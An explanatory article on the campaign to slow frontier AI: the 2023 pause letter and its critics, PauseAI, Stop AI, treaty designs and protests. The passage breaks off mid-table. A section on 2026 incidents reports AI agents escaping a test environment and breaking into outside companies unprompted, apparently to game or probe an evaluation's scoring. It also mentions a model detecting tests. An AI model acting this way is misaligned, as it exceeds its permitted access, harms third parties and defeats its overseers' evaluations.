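# The movement to slow AI development: its demands, its supporters, its reasons and its critics

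## What slowing AI means and how the calls for it grew

The movement to slow AI development is a loose collection of campaigns, open letters, bills and company proposals that aim to delay the most capable AI systems. It emerged publicly in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By December 2026 its supporters included street protesters, unions, students and legislators, as well as the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build those models. Supporters disagree about what should stop, for how long, and who should order it.

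Nearly all of the demands concern *frontier models*, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. They mostly don't cover everyday use of existing AI. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that today's chatbots would carry on exactly as before if work on anything more powerful stopped tomorrow. She points out that people who hear "slow down AI" tend to picture someone unplugging ChatGPT instead.

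### How companies make a frontier model, and where someone could slow them

A company that wants to build a frontier model needs enormous numbers of specialised chips running together in data centres. *Compute* is the amount of computation, and so of chips and electrical power, used to train or run a model. Training is the computation that gives the model its abilities. Its first and usually largest stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and slowest stage, and the one in which a language model acquires its basic capabilities.

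In later, narrower training, developers show the model examples of good answers, reward it for responses that people or other programs rate highly, and set it tasks, such as programming problems, whose results software can check. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, or an *agent*, which carries out many steps on its own with software tools. Much of the work on *alignment*, making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, also happens at this stage. The company then tests the model, often uses it internally, and releases it.

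Someone could slow the process at any of these points. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht sorts the methods into input limits, safety gates and speed limits.

Input limits restrict the use of chips. A government could cap the compute that any company may use for one model and raise the cap slowly. Much of the appeal is that chips are easy to count, but compute is not the same as capability. Rodriguez compares the cap to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. She gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a rival to the best American models in early 2025 after reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. A cap, like a pause, may also create an *overhang*, which is unused capacity, such as chips, that builds up during the restriction and could allow a sudden jump in capability when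 it ends.

Safety gates allow a company to train a model further, or release it, only once the company has shown that it can keep the model under control. Rodriguez likes that the delay lasts as long as the problem does, but she doubts the tests. She reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests was weak evidence of how it would behave outside them. A gate can also come too late, because a dangerous model already exists by the time a company tests it, and thieves can steal it.

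Speed limits act on the rate of progress itself. The main reason for wanting them is that developers already use their models to help build the next ones. The extreme form of this practice is *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build theirs, with little or no human work. A gate at release would not affect this, since the work happens before release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may work on its successors. Leicht thinks lasting control over the pace would require all three types, one after another.

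Outsiders cannot see most of this, so several proposals include *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's and check its safety practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats them as the way to verify any promise to slow down, and cites supervisors who work inside banks as the precedent.

### Six demands on one scale

The demands run, very roughly, from the mildest to the most far-reaching.

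| Demand | What it would stop | What it would leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing: deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it | Progress faster than some agreed rate, or ahead of safety work | Training and research at a slower rate; all existing products |
| Conditional pause: a promise by one developer to pause if the other leading developers do the same | Nothing until the others agree; after that, their training of more capable models | Everything until then; existing products afterwards |
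| Pause: a temporary halt to training models above some level of capability or compute | Training above that level, at every company it covers | Smaller models, safety research and existing products |
| Freeze: a halt to rapid AI development, joined to a call for new rules from Congress | Further rapid development | Presumably the AI that people already use |
| Data-centre moratorium: a temporary halt to building or connecting new data centres | New construction and new grid connections | Training and use of AI in existing data centres |
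| Ban: a legal prohibition on building a stated kind of system, permanent or until set conditions are met | Work on the prohibited kind of system | All other AI |

The order is debatable. A ban comes last because it alone might be permanent. Its usual target is *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, but bills and statements define the word differently, which greatly affects what a ban would cover. A narrow ban on superintelligence might at first halt less work than a pause would, since a pause applies to models that companies are training now. The data-centre moratorium fits the scale worst, because it restricts buildings but leaves companies free to train any model on the chips they already have. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) describes opposition to data-centre expansion as the loudest resistance to AI so far.

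The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made a milder demand than any in the table. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for setting the pace of AI development, but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

The sharpest dispute over terms concerns pacing and pausing. Leicht thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, because development would stop and later resume from a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. A day later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, took nearly the opposite view in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both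 to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing, which looks a lot like pacing.

Even people who follow the subject use the terms loosely. UA.News, in a headline, called Anthropic's decision to delay one model's pretraining by at least six weeks a "six-week pause", though smaller-scale research at the company continued and its chief executive rejects pausing. By the table's definitions, this is pacing by a single firm. Emilie Schario, an engineering executive at the software company Anaconda, told IT Brew, for *The industry wants AI to slow down*, that she could not say whether a slowdown meant no new models or just some regulation, because people did not agree on the word. Leicht complained in November that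 no one knew what pacing would mean in practice, and Mowshowitz (2026) still opened *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* with that question on 2 December. Vague wording probably makes it easier to gather signatures, but it makes a law harder to write and, as Leicht notes, lets opponents attack supporters for things they do not want.

### Who says "slow AI"

"Slow AI" is an umbrella label, and most of the groups it covers use more specific verbs in their names, such as PauseAI, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race, Freeze AI Now and Pacing the Frontier. The phrase does appear in the frontier debate. Rao (2026) uses it in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", to recommend slowing down as a way to develop AI faster.

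Designers, artists and teachers used the phrase "slow AI" earlier and mean something else by it. *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) traces it to Hallnäs and Redström's *Slow Technology* of 2001, which proposed that designers of computing should aim for reflection more than efficiency. Crampton applied the idea to AI in 2020 under three imperatives (think, resist, act local), and Illingworth brought it into university teaching in 2025. Piet's *Slow AI* (2024) takes slow food and slow fashion as models and explores "small", "ancestral" and "esoteric" AI through zines and installations. In Amsterdam, ARIAS's *Slow AI* presents an art-research project that uses the term to mean an anti-colonial relationship with technology. All of these concern how people design, use and think about AI, and none demands that a company delay training its next model.

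### The agent incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names them as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs. Nobody had asked the agents to attack either company. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios says the agents attacked to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, but METR thought their main aim was to find out how the scoring worked.

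Anthropic's Claude models also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. He fears a more capable swarm with the same faults, which he thinks could arrive within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but the incidents are documented, and campaigners cite them as early signs of *loss of control*, when people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests.

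### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

Company founders and chief scientists increasingly lead a campaign that once belonged to sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, according to Axios. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind in 2026 because of AI's growing part in building AI and the Hugging Face incident. Such converts have long faced suspicion, and Amodei mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of *regulatory capture*, meaning rules shaped by the firms they govern to protect those firms from competitors.

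The main dates are these:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.
- May 2023: Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founds PauseAI in Utrecht.
- 13 May 2024: protesters demonstrate across thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute publishes its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition.
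- February 2026: more than 300 people march between AI companies' offices in London, according to Yeni Şafak.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic reveals that its unreleased model Claude Mythos can find and exploit long-hidden flaws in widely used software.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, the first frontier company to do so by Axios's account.
- 9 July 2026: Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.
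- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face incident.
- 28 July 2026: employees of the leading AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports the first wave of signatures, and the count later reaches 1,386.
- September 2026: Amodei publishes his first pacing essay. Alex Sobel in the British Parliament, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in the US Congress, introduce bills to ban superintelligence.
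- 20 October 2026: Freeze AI Now holds the walkout that Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* had advertised with partners from National Nurses United to the Sunrise Movement. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covers the San Francisco rally.
- 14 November 2026: about 150 people join a Stop the AI Race rally outside OpenAI, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»: Συγκέντρωση διαμαρτυρίας στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο*. The organisers had announced gatherings in about 20 cities.
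- 20 November 2026: Africanews' *US* (2026) reports a protest outside Anthropic, newly listed on the stock exchange, where signs read "Ban RSI".
- 21 November 2026: hundreds march to Downing Street with Pause AI UK, as News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes his second essay and announces the delay to Anthropic's next model. Hours later OpenAI's leaders propose flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people.
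- 1 December 2026: Lifland publishes his reply, with its call for a pause in AI research and development.

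## The 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which many people then considered the most powerful AI model in the world. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

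### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Companies could keep selling their existing products, and work on less powerful systems could continue.

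The letter also said that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Taken literally, this stricter principle could halt training for years, and the letter did not name anyone to judge when developers had met the condition. It therefore combined a short pause with something close to a conditional ban, which may explain why readers disagreed so much about what they were being asked to support.

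The letter also called on governments to use the pause to introduce new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of very capable systems and large stocks of compute, watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, auditing and certification, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might need to limit how fast they increased compute. The letter argued that this point had come.

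The letter presents the risks as questions, asking whether to let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and to risk losing control of our civilisation. Only the last two risks come close to extinction.

The letter cited four precedents for stopping a technology: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. The institute later added the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar is the closest match, since that halt was temporary and ended in rules. But the scientists who stopped were mostly academics, and they were not in a commercial race.

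### Who signed

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Bengio, Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and several research scientists at DeepMind also signed. The institute had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. A year after the launch, its executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the total was more than 30,000 (Aguirre, 2024).

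Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters signed it with the names of people who had never seen it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions the false signatures of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. The institute then began to verify each new signature.

### Why they signed

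For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to find out what the signatories believed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The study was a course paper without peer review, and people who answer such an email are probably not typical of the 30,000 signatories. It is still some of the only direct evidence about their motives.

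Almost none of the signatories who replied had signed hoping for a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anyone who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and its reasons were wrong. According to Struckman and Kupiec, a large majority also did not envision the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about.

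Several signatories mainly wanted to be heard. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter would give companies some justification for caution, because each feared falling behind if it slowed down alone. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, because he thought they would make a difference where a thousand signatures would not. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

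Most of the interviewees' worries arose because nobody, including the developers, understood how the models produced their outputs. Winfield called this "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), explained that such a system optimises the objective people specify, which may not be the one they should have specified. The interviewees also worried about misinformation, fraud with cloned voices, emotional attachment to chatbots, badly paid data labellers in poorer countries, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Most brought up jobs, and very few mentioned the environment.

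James Koppel, a software researcher, came closest to the kind of signatory critics had in mind. He argued that people should not build powerful AI if it carries even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, and he thought it was unsafe to develop anything beyond GPT-4. Perilli signed the same letter but did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

### Present harms, hype and longtermism

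The best-known attack on the letter came from researchers whose work it cited. The letter's first footnote begins with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March 2023 the four replied through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group founded by Gebru. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed these.

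The four argued that AI companies were already exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, that synthetic media was damaging the information people rely on, and that a few people were gaining power over everyone else. The letter, they said, addressed none of this. They thought phrases such as "powerful digital minds" made matters worse by encouraging people to trust a chatbot's output and by shifting responsibility from the builders to the machine. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and hold them accountable for what their products do. They also rejected the idea that the only choice was how fast to develop AI, because companies had chosen the race itself for profit.

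Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Sarah Myers West said in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the focus on hypothetical risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement people needed immediately.

The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs and asked for legal liability, so the complaint that it addressed none of the present harms goes a bit too far. But it left out the exploited workers and the appropriated data, and most of its dramatic language was about future systems.

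The Future of Life Institute answered that it cared about both kinds of harm and that work on one did not exclude work on the other. It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. On hype, it admitted that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. This answers the charge of indifference reasonably well, but it is weaker against the charge of distraction, because an organisation can care about two problems while the press covers only one. Nobody on either side measured whether coverage or lawmaking shifted. The interviews give some reason to doubt that they did, since many signatories had used a letter about future AI to get a hearing for complaints about existing AI.

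The critics also attacked the philosophy behind the letter, *longtermism*, which holds that protecting the vast number of people who may live in the far future is among the most important moral duties. The DAIR statement called it a dangerous ideology that ignores harm to living people. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that longtermists had created the problem they now feared by promoting human-level AI as humanity's saviour. In Torres's account, billionaires believed them and companies set out to build it, and then the longtermists panicked at the speed.

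This account may well be right about where some of the money and ambition came from, but it is a weak reason to reject the demand for a pause. A warning can be correct whatever its author thinks about space colonies, and most of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were worried about this century. Vardi, for example, said that people had to deal with "the clear and present danger".

### Too short, too vague, too convenient

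Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that misaligned AI could kill everyone, criticized the letter for not going far enough. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) said that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He thought the important question was what happens after AI passes human intelligence. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and he wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if preventing such runs required it.

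The institute partly agreed with him about the time needed. The six months was a sort of initial request, since the institute said that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that a pause could help gather the political will for it.

Other critics thought that nobody could enforce even a six-month pause. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute proposed measuring the compute used in each training run and stopping runs above a threshold, but gave no figure. In July, Fortune (2023) reported that BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT professionals, had called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. One blogger guessed in *Don't be fooled, the call to pause AI research is purely symbolic* that any international agreement would take a decade, and expected no action until AI caused a disaster.

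Critics also suspected that some signatories stood to gain. Another blogger argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a threshold set at GPT-4 would stop OpenAI first and give its rivals time to catch up. The Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, which made it the largest listed donor, and Musk had fallen out with OpenAI years before. By July 2023 he had launched his own AI company, xAI. None of this explains why thousands of professors signed, but it made it easier for opponents to attack the letter through Musk, its best-known signatory.

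The institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that and that nobody wins by launching an uncontrollable system. The first argument works only for a short pause, so anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's point, or the institute's own admission that the work would take longer, needs a different one.

### What happened instead of a pause

No major developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. When the six months ended in September, Anthony Aguirre complained in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that the companies acknowledged massive risks and a potential need for a pause but would not say when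 or how they would slow down. Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster in the meantime.

The signatories had mostly foreseen why the companies would not pause. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies had no interest in destroying the world but did not trust one another to stop. The letter did not resolve this distrust. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, but it gave no inspector the right to enter a laboratory, and no government took up its request for a moratorium.

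Company heads did sign the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 names, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that many of the leading figures had not signed the March letter.

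Industry leaders could sign the May statement on extinction risk because it committed them to nothing. David Krueger, the researcher who suggested keeping it to one sentence, hoped to attract people who would have disagreed over a longer text. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, described it as a "coming out" for industry leaders who had held such fears in private, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. By the end of May, the warning about extinction had far more prestigious backers, but the call for a pause had gained none.

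Critics repeated the distraction charge more forcefully now that the companies themselves were raising the alarm. Bender, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, wrote that the "AI bros" were shouting about a monster so that nobody would look at their data theft, energy use and biased systems. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in Nature, added that talk of an all-powerful machine makes governments want to own it, which brings investment to the companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It argued that such talk also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that he counted bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent ones.

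Governments also acted, though not to halt AI development. Aguirre lists President Biden's executive order, which told developers to share safety test results with the government; the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries promised to cooperate; and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the letter can at most have added some urgency to it. Reiner believed the companies had also slowed slightly, but admitted that nobody could know.

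The companies responded by publishing safety policies. Anthropic issued one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In these policies, the companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards as those abilities appear. Aguirre criticized this approach, writing that even careful companies were experimenting until the experiments became clearly dangerous and only then considering a pause, like a driver who brakes with the front wheels already over the cliff.

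### The old criticisms in 2026

The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning about AI. Fortune (2026) counted his departure and the employees' letter of that July among at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from the leading AI companies since 2023. The critics of 2023 would recognise many of the warnings, but some of their own arguments have become less convincing.

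The distraction charge has lost the most force against the movement as a whole. Nurses' unions and climate activists backed the Freeze AI Now walkout in October 2026 largely to protest harms to workers and the environment, the same harms that critics say the movement distracts people from. The charge still fits some campaigns. The company employees asked for tools to control the pace of development, and a ban on superintelligence would not help a data labeller or an artist whose work a company has copied.

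The criticism also has a practical version, which seems stronger today than it did in 2023. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made concrete demands of the companies or authorities behind an AI system. As background, it mentions students who forced Britain to withdraw an exam-grading algorithm and activists who blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri. The factors that shaped success included tangible harm that people could attribute to someone, broad coalitions, and institutions able to enforce a result. Extinction is neither tangible nor attributable before it happens, which suggests why a campaign to slow AI would want allies with present grievances. The study deliberately excluded manifestos, so its findings don't show how well open letters work.

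Critics who called the letter hype made two arguments. Bender said in 2023 that no one had built a digital mind or was building one, and many people heard this as a reason not to worry about powerful AI. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did real harm, whether or not they had minds. (Hugging Face was Mitchell's employer when she criticised the letter.) The second argument, that responsibility lies with the builders and not with the machine, applies to that incident at least as well as to anything in 2023.

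Longtermism explains even less of the support for a slowdown than it did in 2023, now that unions support one. Self-interest has become a better explanation because the heads of companies with a lead to protect also support a slowdown. Hardly anyone still defends a fixed term such as six months. The Future of Life Institute itself switched in 2025 to calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Lifland would base the end of a pause on the state of negotiations rather than a set date.

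Of the objections critics raised in 2023, the one about enforcement has weakened least. A compute threshold looks less reliable after DeepSeek, and a rule for American companies still does not bind Chinese ones. The letter called for a "verifiable" pause but gave no way to verify it. Amodei's embedded evaluators would provide one, but only inside companies that let them in.

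## PauseAI, Stop AI and the street protests

In the spring of 2023, while signatures for the open letter were still coming in, Joep Meindertsma was looking online for people to campaign for an international pause. He put his job as head of a software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May. A handful of people came to its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Protesters have since marched in several countries, but their organisations disagree about whom to pressure and whether to break the law.

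### The organisations and their demands

PauseAI is the largest of them. By October 2026 it had groups in 17 countries, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, and its leaders claim thousands of supporters and volunteers. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. In June 2026 its leaders warned that their money would run out in October, and said they needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Maxime Fournes, a deep-learning engineer who helped build the French chapter, now runs the organisation, and Meindertsma sits on its board. National chapters choose their own activities but may not contradict a shared set of positions, and the central office can stop a chapter from using the name. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

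PauseAI's members lobby as well as march. They have briefed more than 40 members of the German parliament, held a conference in the European Parliament and set up a tool that lets a supporter email a politician in under a minute. They want a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general AI systems. Matilda da Rui, PauseAI's head of strategy, told Shaastra that the group is not completely against AI, which can help medicine and science. She fears that humans could lose control of AI, and that people who no longer play a meaningful part in the economy may also lose their political influence.

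Stop AI began in Oakland, California, in 2024. One of its founders, Sam Kirchner, had met the activist Guido Reichstadter through PauseAI. Both wanted to use civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Stop AI demands a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people. SFist reports that the group held small demonstrations around the San Francisco Bay over two years and aims to end the industry altogether.

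Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, leads Stop the AI Race, which organises marches between the AI companies' offices in San Francisco. The group wants a conditional promise from the head of each company, rather than a permanent ban or a treaty as the first step.

In Britain these groups have a newer ally, Pull the Plug, which has different priorities. Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set it up around the end of 2025. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how companies develop AI. An assembly could order a pause, but it could also decide on something else. The group has about 300 members, mostly between 20 and 40 years old, and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry.

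### PauseAI's treaty, step by step

PauseAI has rewritten its proposal several times, but its main idea is still that nobody should train the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It thinks individual countries should start now, above all the United States (or even California alone), because nearly all the leading companies are there. But it does not expect any country to hold back for long while others carry on, so it wants a treaty.

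In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) expected national leaders to agree on the treaty at a summit and every UN member to sign it. Four months later, after three AI summits had produced nothing binding, PauseAI (2025) called for a new, faster treaty-making process that would have to include both the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It did not explain how to get governments to accept this process.

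The treaty would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under the 2025 version, a company that wanted to build a new model would go through these steps:

1. The company asks the agency's permission to train any model above a certain size. PauseAI gives one billion *parameters* as an example, which are the adjustable numbers a model learns during training.
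2. If the model is a general one and exceeds any of three higher limits, the company may train it only if its safety "can be guaranteed". The limits are a trillion parameters, 10^25 computing operations used in training, and an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.
3. Someone oversees the training while it runs.
4. Before release, independent testers check the model for dangerous capabilities, and the agency approves it only if they find none.

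Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in scans, would be exempt. To catch secret training, inspectors would track chips, monitor energy use and finances, visit data centres and chip factories, and encourage whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

The second step is much stricter than the 2023 letter, which asked for safety beyond a reasonable doubt. PauseAI accepts that alignment may turn out to be unsolvable, and says that nobody should ever train such systems if so. Its pause could therefore become permanent, which brings it closer to Stop AI's ban than the name suggests. Proof of safety would not be enough to end the pause either. PauseAI (2026) would let a sufficiently large coalition of countries veto the use of a superhuman system, even if everyone agreed it was safe,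 because they objected to its instructions or the values its makers had given it.

The numbers are now dated. GPT-4 scored about 86% on MMLU, so the limit matched the best models of 2023, but many models have since passed it without doing any obvious harm. Some people who favour slowing AI refuse to endorse PauseAI partly for this reason. One of them pointed out that he could train a billion-parameter model himself. A more sympathetic reader guessed that the website was out of date and took the proposal to mean "keep the current level of AI, regulate stronger AI", which is probably what most of the marchers want. But a treaty needs exact limits, and a fixed limit covers more and more ordinary products as the technology improves.

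PauseAI's longer-term proposals go well beyond regulating a few companies. It expects training to become so cheap that someone could eventually build a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. To prevent that, it suggests restricting the publication of more efficient training methods and limiting improvements in computer hardware. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the proposal compare the restriction on publication to bans on illegal pornography, and the 2026 version compares it to controls on dangerous biological research. Critics object that many people would see this restriction as an attack on free speech. The proposal does follow from PauseAI's premises, though, because limits on large training runs would no longer prevent superintelligence once small runs were enough to build it.

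### The conditional pause and the company heads

Stop the AI Race makes a much simpler demand, that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes that phrase from the group's website. People could still use existing AI systems during the pause, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Researchers who now make models more capable would work on narrower applications and on safety instead. The agreement would also have to cover Chinese developers.

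Trazzi argues that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop". A chief executive who makes the promise gives up nothing until competitors make it too, so a refusal is hard to explain as fear of falling behind. For the same reason, an executive who expects a competitor to refuse can agree without ever having to act. The word "credibly" is important because each company would need a way to check on the others.

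Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closest to agreeing. When a Bloomberg journalist asked him in January 2026 about a collective pause, he answered, "I think so." The group treats this as openness to a conditional pause, and PauseAI (2026) treats it as support in principle. It was a short answer in an interview and did not commit the company to a pause.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at Davos the same month that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race, according to the group's event page, which SFist quotes. Other companies are also in the race, so the remark commits him to little. The group also complained that in February Anthropic had quietly dropped its promise to pause if its AI became too dangerous. Since then Anthropic has called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, but Amodei rejected pausing in his November essay. He now seems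 further from the group's demand than in January, even though he wants to slow down more.

For OpenAI, the group cites the company's charter, which promises to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI. This is a different promise, because the other lab would keep building. Sam Altman went a little further in late July, when he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. The March protesters also visited Elon Musk's xAI.

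Financial Express reported that, as of July, the companies had not responded directly to the group. SFist thought it impossible to get every Chinese company to agree. If that is right, the promise means little. The marchers have at least made it harder for executives to say that nobody is asking them to stop.

### How many people march

Organisers and reporters often give different attendance figures. After the San Francisco march of March 2026, Trazzi said he had organised the biggest AI safety protest in American history, with nearly 200 people. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported "dozens". In London a month earlier, PauseAI counted only the people who marched, while Pull the Plug's higher total included everyone who came during the day.

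| Date and place | Organisers | Turnout, and who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, London | PauseAI | A few dozen (Transformer) |
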